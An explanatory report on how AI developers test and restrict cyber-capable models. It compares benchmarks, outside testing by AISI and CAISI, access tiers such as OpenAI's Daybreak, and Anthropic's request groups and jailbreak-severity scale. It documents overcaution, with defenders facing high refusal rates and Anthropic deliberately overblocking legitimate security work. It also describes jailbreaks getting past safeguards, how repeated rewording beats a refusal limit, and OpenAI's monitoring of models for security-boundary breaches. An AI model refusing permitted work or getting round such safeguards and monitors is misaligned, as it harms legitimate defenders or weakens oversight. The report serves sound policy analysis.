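Companies mostly report different benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine that its members had cited, without claiming that the list was complete. Seven of the nine were cited by only one company, including the only one listed for Microsoft. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had all cited Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all cited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair ordinary bugs and so measures hacking only indirectly.

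The choice of benchmark matters because models have different strengths. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran several developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, on the same benchmarks. Two of the models scored 65.6 and 66.7 per cent on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, but 73.5 and 46.9 per cent on Cybench.

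Companies also allow different numbers of attempts. OpenAI has allowed 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic has reported results from 30 attempts per task on CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws. For GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score, according to Socket, OpenAI combined five attempts per flaw. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of independent attempts has about a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and about a 96 per cent chance in 30. AISI generally averages the results of its attempts instead, so the same model would score about 10 per cent however many attempts AISI ran.

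Readers can't use this arithmetic to convert one company's score into another's, because an average doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose Alder's model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while Birch's always solves ten of them and never solves the other 90. Both average 10 per cent on a single attempt. With 30 attempts per task, Alder's score rises to about 96 per cent and Birch's stays at 10 per cent.

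The right number of attempts to allow a model in a test depends on the attack. A criminal writing an exploit at home can fail 29 times and use the thirtieth version, but an intruder inside a hospital's network may get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the security team.

Computing budgets cause similar problems. Testers usually measure them in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has used limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens for single tasks, and allows 100 million on ranges. It found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near the 100 million limit, so the score partly reflects when the testers stopped. Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. Some testers provide a command line and specialised hacking software, while AISI uses a fairly simple set-up for its single tasks and acknowledges that this understates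 what models can do.

The same tester can get different scores for a model of the same name if the version changes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which AISI received later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A company that tests an early version and releases a later one could therefore fail to notice that the released model has reached a threshold.

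### How tests wear out

OpenAI reported that its models' success on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Scores could not rise by that much again, because only 24 points remained. A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

ExploitBench followed within months. In July 2026, the strongest models that AISI and CAISI had tested reached its top stage, arbitrary code execution, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI then reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Some of the increase may come from counting five attempts together. Socket also relays OpenAI's warning that the model may have been exposed to these flaws before, which would inflate the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit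 the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

AISI's tests have become outdated just as quickly. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models completed rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to about half. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview could solve all six of AISI's longest tasks, which the institute estimates would take an expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt. AISI keeps its 2.5 million token limit partly because, without one, success rates are too high to calculate the length of task a model can handle.

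The institute and its partners then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. OpenAI's Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

A low score on a hard, well-run test is evidence that a model is below a threshold. Once every new model scores near 100 per cent, the test is saturated and the developer loses that evidence, which weakens its case for release. A perfect score on an easy test doesn't show that the model is above the threshold either, so the developer must build a harder test or rely on judgement. Some newer tests are not yet saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real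 systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### How sure a developer has to be

When tests are inconclusive, a developer's judgment depends on how much proof it requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it rated the model Critical. The August statement required only that the evidence leave the possibility open, while the September rating was a finding that Astra had these capabilities.

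Google DeepMind also sets an early-warning level below the threshold. When a model reaches this level, one of its successors might soon cross the threshold, and the warning gives the company time to prepare. OpenAI's preset warning scores have a related purpose.

These standards can make equally capable models look different. Suppose Alder, Birch and a third company, Cedar, each estimate a 30 per cent chance that their model could carry out a whole attack on a hardened target. Alder treats the threshold as crossed unless the chance is below 10 per cent, so it announces that its model has crossed it. Birch treats the threshold as crossed only if the chance is above 50 per cent, so it reports that its model is below the threshold. Cedar announces that its model has reached an early-warning level. Someone who read only the announcements would think that Alder had built the most dangerous model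 and Birch the safest.

The standard of proof also affects how much a company gains from testing well, because poor tests leave a lot of doubt. Under Alder's rule, doubt leads to restrictions, so the company has a reason to pay for better tests that might clear its model. Under Birch's rule, doubt favours release, and a company that tests badly may never find the evidence that would hold its model back.

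A precautionary judgment about one model can become part of how a threshold is defined for others. METR's template describes its biological tier partly by reference to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models *may* have reached their biological thresholds. Under the template, any model with similar scores is presumed to meet the tier unless later evidence indicates otherwise. A company that adopted this text would therefore record that a model had reached the tier even if it was no more capable than models whose developers had only been unable to rule that out.

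### The same tests for several developers

An outside body can remove many of these differences by running every model itself. For its historical comparisons, AISI uses 70 single tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years in the field. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts per task and the same number of tokens.

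Two news outlets reported OpenAI's GPT-5.5's results on AISI's expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores of four models, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's report.

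| Test | Date | Design | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks (AISI) | Spring 2026 | Single tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking into a website | GPT-5.5: 71.4%; Mythos Preview: 68.6%; GPT-5.4: 52.4%; Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6% |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks (AISI; CAISI for Kimi K3) | April to July 2026 | 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview: 3, later version 6; GPT-5.5: 3; Kimi K3: 1 |
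| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 (same testers) | April to July 2026 | As above | Mythos Preview, April version: 22; Kimi K3: 17; Claude Opus 4.6: 16; GLM-5.2: 11 |
| ExploitBench (AISI and CAISI) | July 2026 | 41 known flaws in V8 | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Published December 2026 | Hardened network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

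These tests allow comparisons between developers' models that the companies' own scores can't support. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, from rival developers, were about equally good at the expert-level tasks. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a gap that could easily be chance with so few runs. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 both scored well below the leading closed models of July, which averaged 28.5 steps on the range.

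Outside testing is also inconsistent. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, but the later comparison put the figure at 68.6 per cent. AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone because of how the model was hosted, whereas estimates for other models drew on more tests. The two institutes also measure different things when they estimate how far one country or company is behind another. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber, and put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the American leaders. On AISI's individual cyber tasks, the Pro version of DeepSeek V4 matched a model released five months earlier.

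The Zero Energy range comes closest to the top of the companies' thresholds. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range follows many of the practices that defenders recommend, and nobody deliberately left a way in. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve it, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although in July it had achieved the best result on an older range, The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The older range could not have measured the Astra models' lead.

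AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' ability, not what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Someone reading OpenAI's threshold strictly could therefore question whether the target was hardened. A more serious problem for comparing companies is that AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, the results can't show whether Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic put in the lower of two tiers, is weaker than Astra or just rated on a different scale. The US government has its own benchmark, but it is classified.

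### Expert hours as a common unit

METR's example tier would give every company the same threshold, which a model reaches if it solves half of the challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The November 2025 version of METR's template adds a higher tier at 40 hours, for models that could run sophisticated campaigns lasting several days. AISI and others already use a similar method to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate.

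Two companies could apply even this rule to the same model and reach different conclusions. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on tasks that it calibrated with ten professional security experts. With a budget of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That result is well below METR's line. Lyptus then gave the model ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is above the line, according to the summary of the study in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. METR's rule calls for good elicitation, which favours the larger budget, but it doesn't specify a token budget.

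The required success rate also matters. AISI reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which is shorter than the length it completes half of the time. The expert hours are uncertain too, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. If an expert needs only six hours for a task that the testers rated at nine, a model's success on it shouldn't count towards the tier.

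These doubts no longer matter much at the eight-hour threshold, because the leading models are clearly past it on AISI's tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. But AISI's longest single task takes 12 hours, so these tasks can't show whether a model has reached METR's 40-hour tier.

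The higher tier might not stay useful for long either. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model would go from 8 hours to 40 (about 2.3 doublings) in about 11 months, and the models released that spring improved faster than that. Expert hours are a better common unit than "material" uplift or a "hardened" target, if everyone uses the same tasks, budget and success rate. But the companies would need to agree on longer tasks almost every year, and eight hours is already too low to separate the leading models.

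### From mixed evidence to a probability

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to yes-or-no thresholds in general. Such thresholds class a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as risky, although the two may be almost identical. They also found few numbers in the existing thresholds. One exception is the threshold set by Magic, an AI coding company, which refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI proposed in a trial version of its framework that a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity might count as high-risk, but later dropped the figure.

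Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. In a network for cyber risk, the number of attacks might depend on the model's skill, the number of break-ins on the number of attacks and the quality of defences, and the damage on the number of break-ins. Test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion supply the starting probabilities. When new evidence arrives about one variable, the network recalculates the probabilities of all the others.

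A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Evaluators at Alder think there is a 20 per cent chance that their model can break into hardened networks. A capable model would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, while an incapable one would pass 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had seen the answers. The model passes. The chance that it is capable becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 per cent

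If the model also passes a second test that is equally reliable and has unrelated weaknesses, the chance that it is capable rises to about 69 per cent. Suppose the yearly risk of a disastrous attack is 5 per cent if the model is capable and 1 per cent if it isn't. The estimated risk then rises from 1.8 per cent before the tests to 3.8 per cent after them, so a company with a limit of 3 per cent would have to act.

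This approach handles some problems that a simple threshold can't. If the model might have seen the answers to both tests, the evaluators can add that possibility to the network, and the second pass will count for less. If hospitals start to patch faster, so that a capable model creates a yearly risk of 2 per cent instead of 5, the estimate falls to 1.7 per cent without any change in the model. And if Birch gets a different answer from the same test results, outsiders can find which assumption caused the difference, which they can't do when two companies disagree about the word "sufficient".

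The result is only as reliable as those assumptions, and the 5 per cent in the example is the hardest number to justify. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and that security companies may exaggerate them to sell protection. Networks that treat each step as either a success or a failure also miss partial successes. Unless two companies used the same network and inputs, they could publish precise percentages that are no more comparable than their current thresholds. They would also have to agree on how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues consider a question for society rather than statistics.

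METR's unit is more practical for now because testers can already count solved tasks, whereas the Berkeley method has been applied in full only to phishing. Phishing is very different from the abilities at the top of the companies' scales, such as finding zero-days in hardened software, and for those there are hardly any past attacks from which to estimate the damage.

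## What must a developer restrict once a threshold is reached?

Developers can usually still sell a model that crosses a cyber threshold. Most promise to add safeguards, protect the model's weights from theft, and release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Some also promise to stop development in the most serious cases. At the other extreme, a developer may promise only to run more tests and consider limiting access.

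### What the frameworks require

Once a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally. Before its own staff use the model at large scale, it must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes without anyone asking for them. It must also secure the model during development. Staff write a report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with a safeguard and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

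At the Critical level, OpenAI's guideline is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. A halt is a stronger promise than anything at High, but it lasts only until OpenAI has written the standard and its leadership has decided that the company meets it.

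Anthropic promised much less under version 2.2 of its scaling policy. It committed to testing its models for cyber operations, recording notable results and considering tiered access or a phased release, but not to any particular safeguard. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold, so a model's hacking ability doesn't trigger any requirements under that version. The definitions of the two tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework describe what a model can do but don't specify what the company must then withhold.

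The other companies set out their promises in five 2025 documents: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The Frontier Model Forum still cited the first four in January 2026, but later versions may differ.

| Developer and level | What the company promises | Who decides | What remains open |
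|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard | As above | What the standard is, and so how long the halt lasts |
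| Anthropic, scaling policy 2.2 (since replaced) | Tests, and consideration of tiered access or phased release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether to restrict anything |
| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 | Nothing specific to cyber | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Protection of the weights against professional but opportunistic thieves; a written safety case before outside release | A corporate governance body | Whether the safety case is adequate |
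| Meta, high risk | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level | A leadership team | How much the safeguards reduce the risk |
| Meta, critical risk | A stop to development, with access for only a few experts | As above | Whether safeguards could reduce the risk |
| Microsoft, High and Critical | Extra safeguards and security; a pause if Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce the risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Whether the safeguards suffice and the benefits outweigh the risk |
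| Amazon | No release without appropriate safeguards | Senior leadership | Which safeguards are appropriate |
| xAI | A model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI, with an owner for each risk | Which queries to test |

Almost every promise depends on the company's own judgement of whether its safeguards are good enough. Microsoft's executives also weigh the model's benefits, so they could approve a release that a company looking only at risk would refuse.

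xAI has the one number, but it is less strict than it looks. Suppose a model answers 4 per cent of restricted queries, which is within xAI's limit. An attacker who rewords a request 25 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent.

The Forum gives little guidance on which safeguards are sufficient. It lists options but doesn't recommend a combination, and it notes that many need more research to show that they work.

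### How the restrictions work

The simplest restriction is not to release the model. Its weights stay on the developer's servers, and no customer can send it a request. But someone could steal the weights, and the model could still do damage during tests, so the developer still needs good security.

In a partner-only release, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the developer gives access only to organisations it has picked. With a few dozen partners, the developer can agree with each one on how the model will be used and notice if a partner uses it for something else. Defenders outside the group don't get access, but they benefit when a partner fixes software they use. Identity-verified tiers admit many more people, and the developer relaxes some safeguards for users who prove who they are and what work they do.

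Other restrictions limit what the model does for the people who can use it. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from its weights, a technique called unlearning. It can also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A developer can switch off a classifier for a single vetted customer, but to remove refusals it has trained into the model, it has to train another version.

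Every classifier makes mistakes, and the developer chooses whether to risk blocking more legitimate requests or allowing more harmful ones. Suppose the users of Alder's model send it 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient setting blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones. A strict setting blocks 99 harmful requests and 2,000 legitimate ones, so it stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 1,800 more legitimate ones. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a "safety margin", and gave Claude Fable 5, which it offers to the general public, a larger margin than earlier models had.

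Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time. A request to list the machines on a network or a question about a web server's login page can seem harmless on its own, but an account that asks both about the same hospital, and then asks how to delete the server's logs, is more suspicious. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that its model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk, and that the company considers more context when monitoring high-risk users. Monitoring requires the developer to see what users are doing, but OpenAI keeps no data from some business customers. It warns that it may limit these customers' access to its more permissive models.

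Developers usually combine these measures. If refusals and a classifier each stop 90 per cent of harmful requests, and they fail independently, 1 in 100 gets through. If the same disguise fools both, as many as 10 in 100 get through. A long list of safeguards is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer has tested them together.

Limits on internal use apply to the developer's own staff and its automated experiments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't,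 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models. It also isolates risky experiments from the internet.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's main system of verified tiers began as a way to limit disruption from its own classifiers. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber, with monitors that looked for suspicious activity and that it expected to interfere with some legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, described how users could avoid this interference. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.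 According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its guide for software developers, the company aims for "very few users" to need to join.

By 14 April OpenAI was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were cybersecurity defenders (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

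OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) shows how responses to the same requests differed across three levels of access. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool to check for affected versions instead. The version for vetted users wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, agreed to that too and broke into a test service. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

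The checks also cover account security, because a permissive account is valuable to a thief. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into giving up their passwords. Organisations could confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved users its general models without the system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised cyber models. OpenAI checks users' identities and account security, monitors their use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal assurances. It also announced that, from 1 September, individuals would need hardware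 security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in.

The two tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as to develop an exploit chain or bypass a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them. With Daybreak Blue, the figure was 2.0 per cent, because Blue removes the outer safeguards but not the model's trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0 per cent. Blue therefore gives users little more help with this kind of work than the public gets, although it still helps with reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks.

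OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, so the difference in access didn't come from the threshold. The Preparedness Framework lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards that can justify a release, so The Next Web slightly overstated the point when it concluded that the framework governs capability and not "who gets the keys". But OpenAI decides how much to rely on trust-based access, and the High threshold doesn't determine which customers need a passport check and which need a security key.

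Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported on 5 November that OpenAI had added to the programme another specialised model for finding and patching flaws. The company said it had trained this model to be more cautious about users' intentions.

### Anthropic's four groups of requests

OpenAI's tiers sort users. Anthropic has published a scheme that sorts requests, which it uses to set the classifiers on Fable 5.

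| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or medical equipment, evasion of security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving through a network after a break-in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
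| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic classifies activities by whether they help attackers or defenders more. It acknowledges that defenders regularly carry out some of the prohibited activities. For example, a hospital's security team might try to evade its own antivirus software to test it. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because the possible harm is large and real attackers often use the same techniques.

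The second group causes most of the difficulty. In penetration testing, a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Without the client's permission, this work would be a crime, and the classifier can't easily check whether the permission is real. OpenAI handles this by vetting the user, while Anthropic chose to block the work for Fable 5.

The two companies also differ in which tasks they restrict. Anthropic counts taking malware apart as benign, so an ordinary user should be able to do it with Fable 5. OpenAI lists malware analysis among the tasks for which vetted users meet fewer refusals, which implies that its ordinary users may meet more. OpenAI is more permissive with exploits, since its vetted users can get one for a known flaw, while Fable 5's classifiers should block such requests from everyone.

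Anthropic's boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on what other models can do. If Fable 5 can find a subtle flaw in a hospital's database software and no other widely available model can, the classifier should block the request. Once another developer releases a model that finds the same flaw for anyone who asks, the request moves to the low-risk group. Anthropic reasons that attackers then have the ability already, so blocking it would mostly hurt defenders. The baseline for Anthropic's refusals therefore changes over time, as it does for Amazon's threshold.

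### Rating the failures of safeguards

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Some jailbreaks release a little publicly available information, while others remove nearly every restriction. Companies have had no agreed way to express this difference, so Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

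Evaluators score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise this level but not lower it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

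If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, scoring stops at the first question and the result is level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. The score also depends on the quality of the model's answers. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those two, so the model has supplied less of the expertise the attacker lacked.

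Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used by a vast number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model that month, and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can. The attacker gains a great deal, so the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it produces the same output, the jailbreak is at level 0, because the flaw is now well known, every scanner detects it, and the attacker gains no new capability.

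The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. The later case gets a lower rating because a free scanner would have done as well, even though an attacker could still use Log4Shell to break into a hospital that never updated its software. A company that rated jailbreaks by the damage an attack could cause might put both cases at the same level. Two developers' ratings would therefore be comparable only if they agreed on the baseline and the date of the assessment.

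The draft scale could still make restrictions easier to compare. Most of the frameworks base restrictions on whether safeguards are adequate, and a common measure of how badly safeguards fail would help outsiders judge that. If Alder and Birch both released powerful models to the public, and testers found only level 1 jailbreaks in Alder's but several at level 4 in Birch's, Alder's release would be the more cautious one. Anthropic is developing the scale with its Glasswing partners and calls it an early draft. OpenAI said in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

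### Three tasks under the published rules

Three ordinary security tasks show what these rules mean for users. A technician wants to scan her own hospital's network for weaknesses. A consultant wants an exploit for a flaw the software's maker has already announced, to check that a client's patch works. A researcher wants to find a new flaw in someone else's program.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules detailed enough to answer this question at least partly. The other five companies' 2025 frameworks mainly cover whether to release a model, and don't set comparable rules for individual tasks. The answers below for OpenAI combine its rules from May and August 2026, and those for Anthropic come from its rules for Fable 5.

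| Task | OpenAI, ordinary user | OpenAI, vetted user | Anthropic, ordinary user | Anthropic, vetted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan one's own network | Can get help checking for known flaws, though safeguards may flag legitimate work | Allowed; a simulated attack on live systems may need the higher tier | Often allowed, sometimes blocked; a simulated attack is blocked | No separate rule |
| Write an exploit for a known flaw | Refused in OpenAI's example, with safer help offered instead | Allowed in an authorised test environment; the most permissive models can also test live systems | Blocked | No separate rule; blocked until Anthropic has better access controls |
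| Find a new flaw in third-party code | No clear rule; safeguards may flag the request | Allowed for authorised defensive work, with specialised models in the higher tier | Often allowed if other widely available models could find the flaw, otherwise blocked | No separate rule for Fable 5; Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview |

The technician can do most of her work with either company's public model. The consultant has to pass OpenAI's vetting, and with Fable 5 he would have to write the exploit himself. The researcher faces the least predictable rules. Whether Fable 5 will help her depends on how hard the flaw is to find, which she can't know until she has found it. OpenAI requires her to show that her work is authorised, but she may not have anyone's permission to examine an open-source program.

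### The defenders' objection

Many defenders say the safeguards get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting users didn't always solve the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for approved users, complied with only 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests in the company's own test, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

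Vetting is also easier for some defenders than for others. A large bank has an OpenAI representative, a legal department to sign assurances and a login system that already meets the security rules. A consultant who works alone has to arrange each of these personally or do without, and an independent researcher may have no employer or client to vouch for the work. Independent researchers and lone consultants wait longest when a company first releases its most permissive models to security vendors and operators of critical infrastructure, as OpenAI did in the spring. Criminals don't apply for access, so the delay doesn't hinder those who have another tool.

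Anthropic's request groups create a particular difficulty for independent researchers. Many of them earn money through bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who find and report flaws in their software. Fable 5's classifiers should block bug-bounty work as high-risk dual use. Yet Anthropic argues that responsible reporting of flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and it invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for such reports.

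OpenAI replies that it wants as many legitimate defenders as possible, large and small, to have access. It doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to replace case-by-case decisions with automated identity checks and objective criteria. Both Daybreak tiers are open to applications from individuals as well as organisations, so OpenAI doesn't exclude independents on principle. But automated checks can confirm someone's identity more easily than they can establish whether a particular piece of research is legitimate.

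OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits for the use of its models, and has acknowledged that many organisations have no round-the-clock security team to respond when a flaw becomes public. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, two companies that make security tools for software developers. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It also provides free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Small teams can benefit without passing any checks, because the tools and projects they rely on become safer, but the credits don't help a researcher whose application OpenAI has turned down.

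Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 blocks legitimate work, and defends this as necessary to stop more harmful requests. It may change the classifiers in response to feedback, and it describes the block on high-risk work as temporary. To lift the block, the company needs a reliable way to recognise "known good actors", so independent researchers would then have the same difficulty proving their legitimacy that they already have with OpenAI.

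## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models differently in the first half of 2026?

Between February and June 2026, OpenAI released each of its main new models to the public and restricted only its specially trained cyber versions to vetted users. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Three days after that, a US government order led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone.

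| Date (2026) | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Any logged-in user, with identity checks for frequent high-risk use |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 | The public |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 partner organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public |
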